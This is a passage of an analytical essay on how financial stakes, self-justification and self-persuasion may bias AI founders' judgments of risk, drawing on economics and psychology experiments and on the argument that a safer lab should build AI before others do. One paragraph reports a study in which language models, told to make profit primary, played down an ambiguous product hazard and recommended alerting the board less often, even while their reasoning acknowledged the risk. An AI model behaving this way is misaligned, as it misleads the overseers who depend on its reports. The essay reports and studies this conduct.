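In the last row, the founder's share of the damage falls to a fifth. The distortion is five times as large as in the first row, and the total damage is 25 times as large because it grows with the square of the distortion. Although the stake is the same in every row, a founder who would go ahead only if the chance of catastrophe were below 20 percent would stop in the first two rows and go ahead in the last.

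A founder would die in a catastrophe along with everybody else, which gives them a reason to get the answer right and keeps *c* above zero. But the founder's mistake harms them only through the risk it adds, and almost all of that risk falls on other people. If underestimating the danger raises the chance of human extinction by one percentage point, the founder bears an added 1 percent chance of dying, and so does each of about eight billion others. Bénabou and Tirole cite a similar argument about voters, who lose little by holding mistaken political opinions because one vote hardly ever decides an election.

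A financial stake can also give a person a reason to be accurate. Someone who owns a lot of shares loses a lot by misjudging customers or competitors, so on those questions a bigger holding raises *c* as well as *S*. If both double, the distortion stays the same. Owning shares gives no such reason to be accurate about harm that doesn't affect the share price. The model therefore predicts that founders will judge their market better than they judge the danger to the public. But executives are often overconfident about their own businesses too, which makes the prediction about their market less certain.

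Economists have built fuller versions of the simple model. *Optimal Expectations* (2005), by Markus Brunnermeier and Jonathan Parker, assumes that people enjoy looking forward to good outcomes but later suffer from the worse decisions their optimism causes. It shows that under this assumption a little optimism is nearly always worthwhile, because the pleasure starts at once and a decision slightly off the best one turns out nearly as well. The same reasoning explains why any stake above zero distorts beliefs somewhat in the simple model.

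Bénabou and Tirole's model starts earlier, when people receive good or bad news. They can accept bad news, which improves their decisions but leaves them facing a grim future, or they can play it down, forget it or avoid hearing it. In this model, the more people have put into something they can't easily sell, the more reason they have to deceive themselves about it. Once they believe it will pay off, they invest more, which gives them still more reason to avoid bad news. The simple model leaves out this feedback because it treats the stake as fixed.

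It also leaves out other people. Bénabou and Tirole consider a group whose members share the same fate. When some members ignore a warning and carry on, they make the bad outcome worse for everybody, and so harder for the rest to face. Denial then spreads, which they call "Mutually Assured Delusion". In the model, this is more likely when members have few ways out and when the bad outcome is rare but terrible. An AI company whose staff can't yet sell most of their shares seems to fit that description well. But so do many groups that judged their risks correctly, and investigators studied the supporting cases, such as NASA before its two space shuttle disasters, because they had gone wrong.

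Finally, the formula puts no ceiling on the distortion. Kunda's limit supplies one, since people stop where they run out of respectable arguments.

### From one-dollar bonuses to billions

That ceiling matters when applying laboratory results to AI founders. A founder's $29 billion is billions of times larger than the sums in the court-case experiment, but the founder's beliefs can't be billions of times more distorted. Some evidence suggests that bigger stakes distort beliefs more. In an experiment by Guy Mayraz that Bénabou and Tirole describe, people played farmers, who would gain from a high price, or bakers, who would gain from a low one. Each group forecast the price that suited it, and the bias varied with the money at stake. But these were laboratory sums, and no experiment can randomly assign people stakes of billions of dollars.

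Evidence from outside the laboratory involves larger stakes but is harder to interpret. Rafael Di Tella and colleagues studied squatters, some of whom received legal title to their land more or less by chance. According to Bénabou and Tirole, those who received title came to believe more strongly than their neighbours that people can succeed on their own and that money matters for happiness. A home is a very large stake for a poor family. But people also learn from owning one, so motivated reasoning may not explain all of the change in their beliefs.

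*Explaining Bargaining Impasse* (Babcock and Loewenstein, 1997) describes a survey of Pennsylvania negotiators for teachers' unions and school boards, who had real contracts at stake. The two sides disagreed about which other districts made a fair comparison, and each tended to favour those that helped its case. Autor warns his students that such answers could be tactical. A survey of working negotiators can't rule this out, whereas the court-case experiment was designed to do so.

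The sums of money in drug research are closer to those in AI. *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (2017), a review by Andreas Lundh and colleagues for the medical research network Cochrane, compared studies sponsored by manufacturers with other studies. Sponsored studies were 27 percent more likely to report that the product worked and 34 percent more likely to reach a favourable overall conclusion. Yet they did about as well as the others on standard checks of quality, such as how the researchers assigned patients to treatments, and better on keeping patients and doctors unaware of who got which drug. The bias in the results must have come from something else, perhaps the choice of a weak competing drug or decisions about what to publish.

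Companies pay to test drugs they already have good reason to think will work, which innocently explains part of this. It doesn't explain why the conclusions of sponsored studies also matched their own results less closely. But the review measures what researchers published, so it can't separate those who had convinced themselves from those who wrote what the sponsor wanted. It supports the claim that money on this scale biases judgments a profession has tried hard to protect, but it is weaker evidence that money changes what researchers believe.

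*Wall Street and the Housing Bubble* (2014), by Ing-Haw Cheng, Sahil Raina and Wei Xiong, infers what mid-level managers in the mortgage-securities business believed about housing from the homes they bought and sold for themselves before the crash of 2007 and 2008. Managers who privately expected a crash should have sold their houses or put off buying. On average, the managers did neither, and some groups bought more aggressively. They were paid well out of the housing boom and seem to have believed in it. The study can't show that their pay caused this belief, because people who were already optimistic about housing may have been more likely to choose that work.

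### Founders who are already rich

One objection is that another billion dollars can hardly change the life of someone who already has twenty. Economists often assume that each doubling of wealth adds the same amount of satisfaction. On that assumption, a gain of $2.9 billion means as much to a founder with $29 billion as $10,000 does to someone with $100,000. Most people would be glad of the $10,000, but few would knowingly put strangers in danger for it. If each doubling adds less satisfaction than the one before, which is quite possible, the gain means even less to the founder.

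This objection has some force. It suggests that the jump in founders' wealth since the IPO has probably changed their beliefs much less than one would expect from the dollar figures. But it doesn't apply to the years before they were rich, when they formed many of the beliefs they still hold, or to control and status, which don't obviously become less attractive as people get richer.

Wealth also does little to reduce a leader's desire to think well of themselves. Bénabou and Tirole count moral self-esteem among the things people protect by distorting their beliefs. A founder who decided that the work was too dangerous would have to accept that they had spent ten years making the world less safe. By this reasoning, the pressure to keep believing in the work grows with the years a person has put in, however much they own. The same reasoning would apply to a modestly paid campaigner who has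 spent ten years warning that AI will kill everyone. The idea is plausible, but nobody seems to have tested it on billionaires.

The experiments give another reason not to put too much weight on the size of the fortune. The people in the court-case study had at most a few dollars to gain, which suggests that having a side influenced them more than the money did. *The Profit Alignment Problem* (So, 2026) tested language models, which own no shares. Each of eight models played a financial assistant at a fictional maker of cleaning products. It received a document about a possible hazard, along with reassurance from an in-house expert. In one example, workplace accidents had risen from one to two to four over three quarters. In some trials, the instructions also made profit the primary objective.

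Across 3,600 trials, the main version of that instruction made answers that dismissed the risk 6.8 percentage points more common. Recommendations to alert the board fell from 74.4 to 60.5 percent, and severity ratings for the same hazard also fell. In a follow-up with four of the models, an instruction to put safety first made almost no difference. Three of the eight models in the main experiment hardly changed their answers. According to So, every model alerted the board when the danger was clear, such as an immediate fire-safety violation, whatever its instructions.

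A model following an instruction is a poor stand-in for a person with something to gain, and it may also have learned the pattern from the human writing it was trained on. The study is therefore weak evidence about founders' minds, but it does show that a goal can bias how ambiguous evidence is interpreted, even without any personal reward. More than 99 percent of the models' written reasoning acknowledged the risk, including in cases where the answer then dismissed it. If people can do the same, a leader's willingness to talk about the danger of AI doesn't show that they are giving it enough weight.

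## Coming to believe what one has already done or said

A person can come to hold a convenient belief even with nothing more to gain from it. One way this happens is self-justification, in which people adjust their beliefs after a choice so that the choice looks right. A founder who has already built a dangerous model would like to think that building it was right, even after selling every share. Another is self-persuasion, in which people come to believe a claim by arguing for it. A founder who has told investors for ten years that their company is the careful one may end up believing it.

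### One dollar or twenty

In the classic experiment on self-justification, *Cognitive Consequences of Forced Compliance*, Festinger and Carlsmith (1959) had male students at Stanford University spend half an hour putting spools on a tray and emptying it, then another half hour giving pegs a quarter turn at a time. The experimenter then said his usual assistant was away, and offered some of the students $1 and others $20 (more than $200 in today's money) to tell the next participant the tasks had been fun. Afterwards, an interviewer who seemed unconnected with the experiment asked all the students to rate it on scales from −5 to +5.

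| Group (20 students each) | How enjoyable the tasks were | Wish to take part in a similar experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Told nobody the tasks were fun | −0.45 | −0.62 |
| Received $1 to say so | +1.35 | +1.20 |
| Received $20 to say so | −0.05 | −0.25 |

The students who got $1 liked the tasks best. Leon Festinger had predicted this from his theory of cognitive dissonance, according to which people feel discomfort when two of their thoughts conflict and try to get rid of that discomfort. "The tasks were dull" conflicts with "I said they were fun", but having a good reason for the lie reduces the discomfort.

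Festinger and Carlsmith say that the amount of dissonance depends on the fraction D/(D + C), where D is the weight of the thoughts that clash with what the person said and C is the weight of those that fit it. Suppose the dullness of the tasks has a weight of 4. If $1 has a weight of 1, the fraction is 4/(4 + 1), or 0.8. If $20 has a weight of 12, it is 4/(4 + 12), or 0.25. The students could not take back what they had said, and it is hard to persuade oneself that a dollar is a lot of money, so the easiest way for the $1 group to reduce the dissonance was to decide that the tasks had been quite interesting.

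The groups were small, and the researchers left out 11 of the 71 students, including some who refused the money or admitted that the tasks were boring. Seven were from the $1 group and four from the $20 group. If the $1 group lost more of the students who most disliked the lie, that would have raised its average.

In the 1960s Elliot Aronson, a former student of Festinger's, argued that dissonance is strongest when an act conflicts with a person's view of themselves. On this self-concept version of the theory, the $1 students were troubled because they thought of themselves as decent people and had misled a stranger for almost nothing, which would not have bothered a habitual liar. If Aronson is right, an AI leader who entered the field to protect humanity is under more pressure to justify the work than one who only wanted to get rich.

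### What a replication in 39 laboratories found

Later researchers mostly varied how free people felt to refuse instead of how much they were paid. In dissonance theory, a free choice has the same effect as a small payment, because it leaves people without an outside excuse for what they did.

In *A Multilab Replication of the Induced-Compliance Paradigm of Cognitive Dissonance*, Vaidis, Sleegers and colleagues (2024) tested this with 4,898 students at 39 laboratories in 19 countries, and kept 3,822 for the main analysis. At nearly every laboratory, the topic was a rise in tuition fees, which most students opposed. Experimenters told one group to write arguments for the rise, and asked a second group to do the same but reminded them that they were free to refuse. A third group wrote about other university policies. Then everyone rated the fee rise from 1 to 9.

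The expected effect of choice did not appear. Students who had been free to refuse rated the fee rise 2.60 on average, and students who had simply received the instruction rated it 2.66. The difference was 0.03 standard deviations, opposite to the predicted direction. The 1983 experiment on which Vaidis and colleagues based their design had found an effect of 2.4 standard deviations, but with only ten students in each group.

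Writing the arguments still had an effect. Students who had written about other policies gave the fee rise an average rating of 2.14, about half a point lower than those who had freely argued for it. The difference was small (0.26 standard deviations), but it remained in several versions of the analysis.

It is less clear that dissonance caused the change. The students who argued for higher fees did report more discomfort and inner conflict than those who wrote about something else. But among those who had freely chosen to argue for the fee rise, the most uncomfortable ended up liking it least. If people changed their minds to relieve discomfort, one would expect the opposite. The students may just have thought of decent arguments for higher fees and found them convincing.

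Critics objected that the students without a choice had not felt very constrained. These students rated their freedom to refuse at 4.44 on a scale from 1 to 9, compared with 6.50 among those whom the experimenters had reminded of that freedom. In *From the Illusion of Choice to Actual Control* (2024), Pauer and colleagues reanalysed the data and found that only students who reported feeling free moved towards the position they had argued for.

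Sleegers, van Leeuwen and colleagues (2024), in *When Replication Fails*, answer that a student with firm views on fees might both feel less free and be less likely to change their mind. They also found nine earlier studies in which the no-choice group felt even freer, yet the results still counted as support for the theory. They agree that one failed replication doesn't refute dissonance theory. But most of the older experiments they list had only about 10 to 25 people per group, so the replication is a good reason to trust that literature less. The replication did not vary the payment, so it is only indirect evidence about the $1 and $20 result.

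### Does a fortune strengthen the belief or weaken it?

Self-justification and motivated reasoning make opposite predictions about how pay affects belief, though people who say that AI leaders have talked themselves into believing in their work often treat the two as the same thing. In classic dissonance theory, a well-paid person has less need to convince themselves that their work is right, because the pay already explains why they do it. Motivated reasoning predicts that high pay increases this need, because the person has more to lose if the work turns out to be wrong.

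Suppose Daniel, the invented founder, turned down a large salary elsewhere to start his company. In its first years he drew little pay and his shares had no market price, but he later became a billionaire.

| Theory | Pressure to believe in the early years | Pressure to believe once he is rich |
|---|---|---|
| Classic dissonance theory | Strong, because he can't explain his sacrifice by the pay | Weaker, because the money explains why he carries on |
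| Self-concept version | Strong, because he thinks of himself as a decent person | Still strong, because endangering people for money would be worse than doing it for a cause |
| Motivated reasoning | Weaker, unless he already hopes the shares will make him rich | Strong, because he has billions to lose |

A 1967 experiment suggests that both predictions about money can be correct. Darwyn Linder, Joel Cooper and Edward Jones paid students to write essays against their own views. The smaller payment changed the students' opinions more when they felt free to refuse, while the larger payment changed them more when they had no choice. Founders choose their work freely, so on this evidence the lean years should have convinced Daniel more. But each group had only about ten students, and Vaidis and colleagues have since found no effect of choice in a sample many times larger.

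Asking whether the money is already secure reconciles the predictions better. The Stanford students had their $20 before the interview and would have gained nothing by deciding that the tasks were fun. Each of Anthropic's founders likewise has about $280 million from the IPO, which doesn't depend on whether the next model is safe. That cash can serve as an excuse for past work, as the $20 did. The other $29 billion or so of each founder's fortune is in unsold shares, whose value depends on what happens next. Nearly all of a founder's fortune therefore encourages motivated reasoning.

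A belief that Daniel formed to justify his early sacrifice could also last long after he stopped needing the justification. His defenders might cite the salary he gave up as proof that he believed in the work, and it is decent evidence that he was sincere. But if dissonance theory is right, giving up the salary may also have strengthened his belief, whatever the evidence for it. The same applies to someone who leaves a good career to campaign against AI for very little money, and who, on the classic theory, has more to justify than the billionaire does.

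### Putting more into a failing plan

Self-justification can also affect what people do next. Suppose Ruth approved a product that turns out to cause harm. Withdrawing it would mean admitting she was wrong, so she spends more on fixing and promoting it. Researchers who study organisations call this escalation of commitment.

In Barry Staw's experiment, reported in *Knee-Deep in the Big Muddy* (1976), business students played executives who chose which of a company's two divisions would receive research money. They then saw how that division had performed and divided another $20 million between the two. Some students skipped the first decision and inherited another executive's choice. Students whose own choice had gone badly gave that division about $13 million on average, while every other group gave the previously chosen division around $9 million.

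Being responsible for the choice seems to have made the difference, rather than the division's need for money. The students who had inherited a struggling division saw the same poor results but did not give it much extra money.

Staw, Sigal Barsade and Kenneth Koput found a similar pattern in 132 Californian banks that they followed for nine years. The banks wrote off more bad loans after senior executives had left. The new executives had not approved those loans, so they had less to defend. But they also had a reason to declare the losses early, while people would still blame their predecessors, so self-justification isn't the only possible explanation.

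The influence of past investment can fade. In a 1985 experiment by Hal Arkes and Catherine Blumer, a university theatre gave discounts to randomly chosen season-ticket buyers. In the first half of the season, people who had paid full price went to about 4.1 plays, compared with 3.3 for those with a discount. In the second half there was no clear difference. However, the ticket buyers paid only once, while a founder puts in more time, money and reputation every year.

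AI companies also lack the new executives who seem to have helped the banks, since many of the people who made the original decisions still run them. Anthropic's founders bet in 2021 that a careful company at the frontier would make the whole industry safer. If competitors speed up to keep pace with Anthropic, that could mean the bet was a mistake, or that Anthropic needs more money and computing power to influence them. Escalation of commitment would make the founders favour the explanation that calls for more money. They could still be right, since many good plans go badly for a while, but executives who had not made the bet would find it easier to judge which explanation is correct.

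### Deceiving oneself to persuade others

Founders have also spent years talking about their work, and there is an evolutionary theory of why this might change what they believe. Liars can give themselves away by looking nervous or contradicting themselves. In *The evolution and psychology of self-deception*, von Hippel and Trivers (2011) argue that people evolved to deceive themselves because it helps them deceive others. Someone who believes a false claim shows no signs of lying and doesn't have to keep the truth in mind while hiding it. If others discover the falsehood, they may also punish the speaker less. Overconfidence also brings social advantages, such as influence over other people.

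One objection to the theory is that most people detect lies only slightly better than chance in experiments, so liars would seem to have little need to deceive themselves. Supporters reply that volunteers in these experiments judge strangers in brief encounters, while a business partner or spouse has years to notice that something is wrong. Researchers can't observe how self-deception evolved, but they can test whether people who expect to persuade others become more confident in private, and whether that confidence makes them more persuasive.

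In *Self-Persuasion* (2021), the economists Schwardmann, Tripodi and van der Weele studied this at debating competitions. Two of them had already run a laboratory experiment in Munich, published in 2019. After 288 people took an intelligence test, half of them learned that they could earn €15 by convincing interviewers that they had done well. Everyone then privately estimated their chance of being in the top two of their group of four, with a reward for accuracy. The average estimate was 62.0 percent among people who expected to persuade interviewers and 57.8 percent among the others, compared with a correct average of 50 percent.

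Leaving out one unusually pessimistic person made that result statistically insignificant. But the gap was larger in a second experiment with 400 people, where the averages were 60.8 and 54.4 percent. Across both experiments, the effect was about 0.3 standard deviations.

The Munich researchers also tested whether confidence makes people more convincing. They gave people feedback on the test that was sometimes wrong by chance, which made some more confident than others who had done equally well. Each extra percentage point of private confidence raised the interviewers' estimate of that person's chance by about 0.3 points, though each person said only one sentence. Soldà, Ke and colleagues (2020) also found that people who expected to persuade others overestimated their own performance, though the effect was smaller than in the Munich study, at about 0.1 standard deviations. The extra confidence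 made them more persuasive. When they could look for information about their performance, they searched in a way that brought more flattering answers.

### Debaters who came to believe their side

The debating competitions came closer to real persuasion. The 473 participants came from 58 countries and had practised debating for more than two years on average. In each round they learned the topic, received a side at random and had 15 minutes to prepare. Just before speaking, they answered questions privately, again with rewards for accuracy. For a debate on the free movement of people in the European Union, for example, they estimated the chance that more than 35 percent of Britons surveyed saw more disadvantages than advantages in Europe's passport-free area.

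| What Schwardmann and colleagues measured before the debate | Gap between the two sides | Gap in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|
| Belief in facts that help one side | 7.2 percentage points | 0.26 |
| Chance that the same side would win most of the debates in other rooms | 5.9 percentage points | 0.23 |
| Money given to a charity linked to one side | About a tenth of a step on a nine-step scale | 0.05 |

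The two sides had given the same answers about facts before they knew the topics, so preparing to argue must have caused the gap. At the online competitions, the judges, who had no side to argue, answered the same questions, and their average fell between the two sides' averages. The difference in donations was small enough to be due to chance, so debaters changed what they thought was true more than what they would pay to support.

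These effects are only about a fifth as large as the average in earlier laboratory studies, but they were hard to remove. Hearing the other side for an hour did not reliably shrink them, although debaters could name more opposing arguments afterwards. Raising the reward for accuracy from €5 to €50 made no clear difference. In the simple model of distorted belief, people should distort their beliefs less when errors have worse consequences, though this test was too imprecise to rule out a modest reduction. More experienced debaters were about half as biased about facts but just as confident in their side.

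Schwardmann and colleagues found some support for the idea that believing in their side helps debaters win. Debaters whose earlier beliefs happened to match their side scored slightly higher, though this could have been chance. The bias may also have a simpler explanation. While preparing, debaters thought of almost one more argument for their own side than for the other, and they may not have allowed for having looked harder on that side. If so, they persuaded themselves by accident, and evolution need not have favoured self-deception.

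### Years of pitching

Founders argue for their companies far more often than these debaters argued for any position. They tell investors that the company will succeed, recruits that the work is worth doing, and governments that the company is careful. A founder who sounds unsure may lose the investment or the recruit. Founders also argue the same side for years instead of switching sides between rounds as debaters do.

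AI leaders also tell some audiences that the technology is dangerous, so self-persuasion could strengthen their belief in the danger as well as their belief in their own company. It could likewise strengthen the beliefs of critics who campaign for years.

When people come to believe what they have said, strategic speech becomes harder to tell apart from conviction. Suppose a founder exaggerated the company's commitment to safety in 2016 to attract researchers. After ten years of repeating the claim, the founder may sincerely believe it. That sincerity would not show that the founder believed the claim in 2016, and old statements that look calculating would not prove that the founder is lying now.

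Schwardmann and colleagues speculate that self-persuasion may have played a part in the rise and fall of Theranos, a blood-testing company whose technology did not work the way its founder, Elizabeth Holmes, had told investors it did. In 2022 a jury convicted Holmes of defrauding investors, a crime that requires intent to deceive, so the case fits deliberate deception at least as well as self-persuasion.

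The biggest gap in the evidence is how long self-persuasion lasts. On the second day of the online competitions, the debaters' bias about facts was about 80 percent as large as right after the debates, but the researchers could not contact them after that. Nobody knows whether the effect keeps growing over hundreds of pitches or levels off after the first few. A founder who believed in the company before the first pitch also has less room to become more convinced than a debater assigned a side at random.

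One study of financial advisers suggests that people can go on believing their own sales pitch for years. Juhani Linnainmaa, Brian Melzer and Alessandro Previtero found that Canadian advisers put their own savings into the same kinds of expensive funds that they recommended to clients, and kept doing so after they had left the industry and no longer had anyone to persuade. But they may have believed in these funds before they sold any, and chosen the job for that reason.

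## The argument that someone worse would build it

Anyone who pitches a technology while calling it dangerous has to explain why they are building it. AI founders often give the replacement argument, that someone less careful will build it if they do not. In full, it depends on four claims:

1. Someone will build powerful AI whatever we do.
2. We are safer than whoever would take our place.
3. Our entry doesn't speed up the race enough to cancel that gain.
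4. Being at the frontier lets us influence how other developers and governments behave.

A company could still make a case without the claim about influence, but it needs the other three claims. For instance, if nobody else would build the technology, the safest course is not to build it.

### From Altman's email to Amodei's essays

On 25 May 2015, Altman emailed Musk that it was "almost definitely not" possible to stop humanity from developing AI. If it was going to happen anyway, he wrote, it would be good "for someone other than Google to do it first". Google had bought DeepMind the year before. Altman proposed a "Manhattan Project for AI" at Y Combinator, the start-up investor he then ran. The message is in *OpenAI email archives*, a compilation of emails that came out through Musk's lawsuit and on OpenAI's website.

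In his email, Altman claimed that AI was coming and hinted that Google was the wrong company to build it. He didn't consider whether a second laboratory would speed up its development. In June he added reasons to think the new laboratory would be safer. Safety would be "a first-class requirement" and a foundation would own the technology. Five people would decide how to use it when it wasn't obvious what would be good for the world, and Altman suggested himself, Musk, Bill Gates and two other technology billionaires.

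Altman also wanted the researchers' financial rewards to be "uncorrelated to what they build", which he thought would reduce the conflict of interest. In November 2015 Musk objected that even shares in Y Combinator would muddy the researchers' incentives, according to emails OpenAI published. OpenAI later gave its staff equity despite these concerns.

Anthropic's founders left OpenAI and started their company in 2021. Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023) gives a different reason for building AI, which is that safety researchers need to study the most advanced models. It argues that some dangers may appear only in systems close to human level, that some safety methods work only on large models, and that if large models are very dangerous, only experiments on them are likely to prove it. Anthropic admitted that this creates a "difficult trade-off", because safety research could itself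 speed up dangerous technology. To limit this risk, Anthropic said, it generally did not publish its work on making models more capable, and after training the first Claude in spring 2022 it put safety research ahead of a public release.

In *Anthropic*, his notes on that document, Matuschak found it unpersuasive because it never discusses anyone's incentives. He wrote that the founders, funders and employees would all face strong pressure to accelerate, so a promise to resist it needs a long justification. Anthropic did acknowledge that its expectation of rapid progress might be "biased by our work on AI development", but Matuschak was worried about a different bias, the one created by incentives to accelerate.

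Amodei makes the case most fully in two essays from autumn 2026. In the September essay, he argues that not building AI would either deprive humanity of its benefits or leave the technology to authoritarian powers, while building it too fast would be reckless. In the November essay, he compares the world with an imagined one in which Anthropic doesn't exist, and claims that the real one is safer. As an example, he says that when a candidate accepts a job because of some responsible practice at Anthropic, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down why. After a few such messages, he says, those companies become much more interested in the practice.

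Altman's 2015 email was about Google building AI first, while Amodei's essays warn about an authoritarian government doing so. The difference may only reflect changed circumstances, since Chinese developers were not an obvious threat in 2015. The founders may also have decided to build AI and then looked for the best available reason.

### Would someone build it anyway?

This claim is strong for a single company in 2026. ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026) reports Amodei's view that only a few months usually separate the American AI companies, and that they seldom lead Chinese developers by more than a year. If he is right, closing Anthropic tomorrow would set the frontier back by months at most. Stephen Downes's commentary on Amodei's September essay repeats Anthropic's statement that a pause by one laboratory "would change who the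 front-runner is" without giving society the chance to deliberate.

The claim was weaker when the founders first relied on it. Altman may have been right that nobody could stop AI forever, but it doesn't follow that someone else would have built it by the 2020s. The founders also helped make the claim true. In 2019, several future founders of Anthropic worked out "scaling laws", which describe how AI models improve predictably with more data and computing power, and the same team led the work on OpenAI's GPT-3. Those results helped persuade the industry that powerful AI was close. Others might well have reached similar results soon afterwards, since researchers at the Chinese company Baidu had published similar regularities in 2017.

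AI companies might be able to stop AI together even if none of them can alone. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, argues that nothing about the future of AI is inevitable, because new technologies develop in whatever direction makes money and regulation can change what makes money. *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* is fairly pessimistic about restraint in practice, especially between countries, but points out that governments have made efforts on the necessary scale when they had the political will.

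In September the founders supported a slower pace, which gives some reason to doubt that the race has to continue at its present speed. Posts such as Musk's "Dario is right", quoted in *Musk and Altman back Anthropic chief's call to slow AI race* (Ingham, 2026), require no sacrifice. But a leader who builds AI only because others will should be eager to find a way for everyone to slow down. Amodei's September plan tries to find one by asking companies in democracies to agree on limits, with government help where the law makes such agreements difficult, and asking democratic governments to seek a deal with authoritarian ones. In November he added an outline for legislation, including a speed limit on AI systems that improve themselves.

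Karpf thinks Amodei is sincere but argues that all his proposals benefit Anthropic, for example by making competitors adopt tests Anthropic already uses. That is a good reason for someone else to write the rules, but it doesn't show that the proposals are bad for the public, because a careful company would gain from strict rules whatever its motive for supporting them.

The claim about China also has two parts, and critics mostly attack the second, that a Chinese lead would be dangerous. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, accepts that the United States cannot simply stop while China continues, but finds the danger of a Chinese lead "more asserted than demonstrated". He asks how a small advantage in AI models would turn into military domination, and why anyone should assume that the United States would still control AI powerful enough for that. Grace (2026), in *AI as a Trojan horse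 race*, argues that going fast isn't clearly good even for a purely selfish country, because the first country to build a very powerful AI gains no advantage if it loses control of it.

### Founders who each thought the others unsafe

OpenAI exists because Altman and Musk did not want Google to build AGI first. In February 2016, Musk wrote that it would be "really bad news" if DeepMind won, because of its "one mind to rule the world philosophy". Transformer's *New OpenAI emails reveal a long history of mistrust* collects several such remarks, including a report that Musk feared Hassabis could create an AI dictatorship. By 2017, Brockman and Sutskever had the same fear about Musk. Anthropic's founders left OpenAI, Musk started xAI to compete with OpenAI, and Sutskever left to found Safe Superintelligence.

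AI lab leaders can't all run the safest company. If Altman thinks OpenAI is safer than xAI and Musk thinks the opposite, at least one of them is wrong, even though both know the field well and may be sincere. A founder's confidence in their company's safety is therefore poor evidence that it is safer than its rivals.

The replacement argument requires only that a company be safer than whatever would replace it, not that it be the safest of all. Several companies could meet that standard if the replacement would be very careless.

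Outside comparisons give Anthropic some support. In July 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that has campaigned for a pause in AI development, published grades from a panel of independent experts. Anthropic got a C+, OpenAI a C, Google DeepMind a C− and xAI a D. But no company scored above a D for its plans to prevent an existential catastrophe, so Anthropic could be safer than its competitors and still be very unsafe.

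The comparison should also include what the founders would have done otherwise. Anthropic's founders were among OpenAI's most safety-minded staff, and they might have made it more careful if they had stayed. They might instead have lost every argument there. Nobody can observe what would have happened, so a founder has a lot of freedom in imagining it.

### How much speed can a safer company afford?

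There is good evidence that new companies intensify the race. On the day OpenAI was announced, Altman told Musk that DeepMind was about to make "massive counteroffers" to its researchers. OpenAI raised each founding team member's salary by $100,000. Two months later, Brockman asked how far to go in bidding for new recruits, and Musk told him to go higher or they would "get whipped by Deepmind".

Amodei writes that Anthropic can pull other companies towards better practices more strongly when it leads, but he acknowledges that being ahead "also accelerates the field". Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that Anthropic is leading two races, one towards safer practices and one towards superintelligence (AI far more capable than people), and that competitors follow it in both. Mowshowitz thinks the extra influence from leading does not justify the acceleration,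 since Amodei concedes that a company in second place has some influence too.

Anthropic's influence on other labs is plausible but hard to measure. In September 2023, Anthropic published a policy of strengthening safeguards as its models gained more dangerous capabilities. OpenAI published a comparable framework in December 2023, and Google DeepMind published one in May 2024. Those two labs may have copied Anthropic, or all three may have responded to the same pressure from governments and researchers.

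A made-up example shows how these considerations trade off. Suppose that without a new company, the first developer of very powerful AI would have a 20 percent chance of causing a catastrophe. The new company has a one in four chance of getting there first, and if it did, it would have a 10 percent chance of causing one. If nothing else changed, its entry would lower the overall risk from 20 percent to 17.5 percent.

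Now suppose that the company's entry also makes powerful AI arrive sooner, and that each lost year adds 5 points to the risk because researchers have less time to make AI safe. Losing six months adds 2.5 points, which cancels the whole gain. If the company speeds things up by more than that, its entry makes the world more dangerous.

In general, let *p* be the company's chance of getting there first, *d* the number of points by which it is safer than its competitors, *i* the number of points by which its influence lowers their risk, and *k* the number of points that each lost year adds. The break-even point in years is:

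(p·d + (1 − p)·i) / k

With *p* at one in four and *d* at 10 points, the break-even point varies a great deal:

| Effect on the competitors' risk | Each lost year adds 2 points | Each lost year adds 5 points | Each lost year adds 10 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 points lower, because they copy its safety practices | 24 months | about 10 months | about 5 months |
| None | 15 months | 6 months | 3 months |
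| 2 points higher, because they cut corners to keep up | 6 months | about 2 months | about 1 month |

The example includes only risk, but earlier AI would also bring earlier benefits, such as cures. Amodei, whose father died of a disease that became curable a few years later, gives these benefits a lot of weight.

Amodei's own writing suggests that losing time to prepare is dangerous. In September he wrote that an extra year or two before AI reaches critical levels, if developers used it well, could "greatly reduce" the risk that something goes seriously wrong. If one extra year would halve a 20 percent risk, each lost year adds about 10 percentage points, and losing only three months would cancel out the safety benefit of a new company without influence.

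Amodei replies that a pause made little sense in 2023, because researchers could learn little about controlling powerful AI from the weak models of the time, whereas today's models are "an almost endless gold mine of insight". If so, months lost before 2023 because of Anthropic's founders would matter less than months lost now. But speed would also do the most harm now, when, according to Karpf, Anthropic is winning the race. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, estimated in November 2026 that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year before. Amodei concludes that developers should now slow down, and Anthropic has delayed one training run.

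### What people do when they can blame a replacement

Economists have tested whether people use "someone else will do it" as an excuse. In a 2013 experiment by Armin Falk and Nora Szech, students could receive €10 by agreeing to have a healthy mouse killed. About 46 percent agreed when they decided alone. In another version, buyers and sellers bargained over €20, and a mouse died whenever a pair made a deal. When one buyer faced one seller, about 72 percent of sellers were willing to trade for €10 or less. When there were several of each, and a seller could reason that another seller would take the deal, about 76 percent were willing.

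Bartling, Fehr and Özdemir found the same gap when they repeated the experiment, but traced it to a flaw in the design. People in the market had made the decision many times, while people deciding alone had made it only once. When both groups repeated their decisions, the gap disappeared. The 2013 figures are therefore weak evidence about the effects of either markets or excuses.

*Diffusion of Being Pivotal and Immoral Outcomes* (Falk, Neuber and Szech, 2020) tested the excuse more directly. Of 252 participants, 124 each chose alone between receiving €10 and saving one mouse. The other 128 decided in groups of eight, with eight mice per group. Anyone who chose the money received €10, but if even one person in a group did so, all eight mice died. Significantly more people chose the money in the groups, although each person's choice could kill eight mice instead of one, and every mouse in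 the group version died.

The excuse was largely accurate here. If each of the other seven people chooses the money with a probability of 46 percent, the rate in the 2013 experiment, the chance that all seven refuse is just over 1 percent (0.54⁷). A person who refused would almost certainly have given up €10 and saved nothing. The researchers asked about these beliefs only after people had chosen, so the answers could have been self-justification. But in a later version of the experiment, outsiders with nothing to justify made very similar predictions.

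That version replaced the mice with a choice between keeping €10 and giving €15 to a charity for children with cancer. Again, people in groups took the money more often than people deciding alone. When they made the same choice a second time, people in groups became more selfish, while those deciding alone did not. In some groups, members decided one after another, and once they learned that somebody had already taken the money, hardly anyone still refused it.

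The AI race resembles this last version, because each founder since 2015 could see that others had already started. But a second AI company can make the race faster, whereas a second person who took the money did no further harm to the charity, because the first had already cost it the group's donation. The participants also could not improve the outcome by joining in, so they could only say that joining made no difference, while AI founders say that it makes things better.

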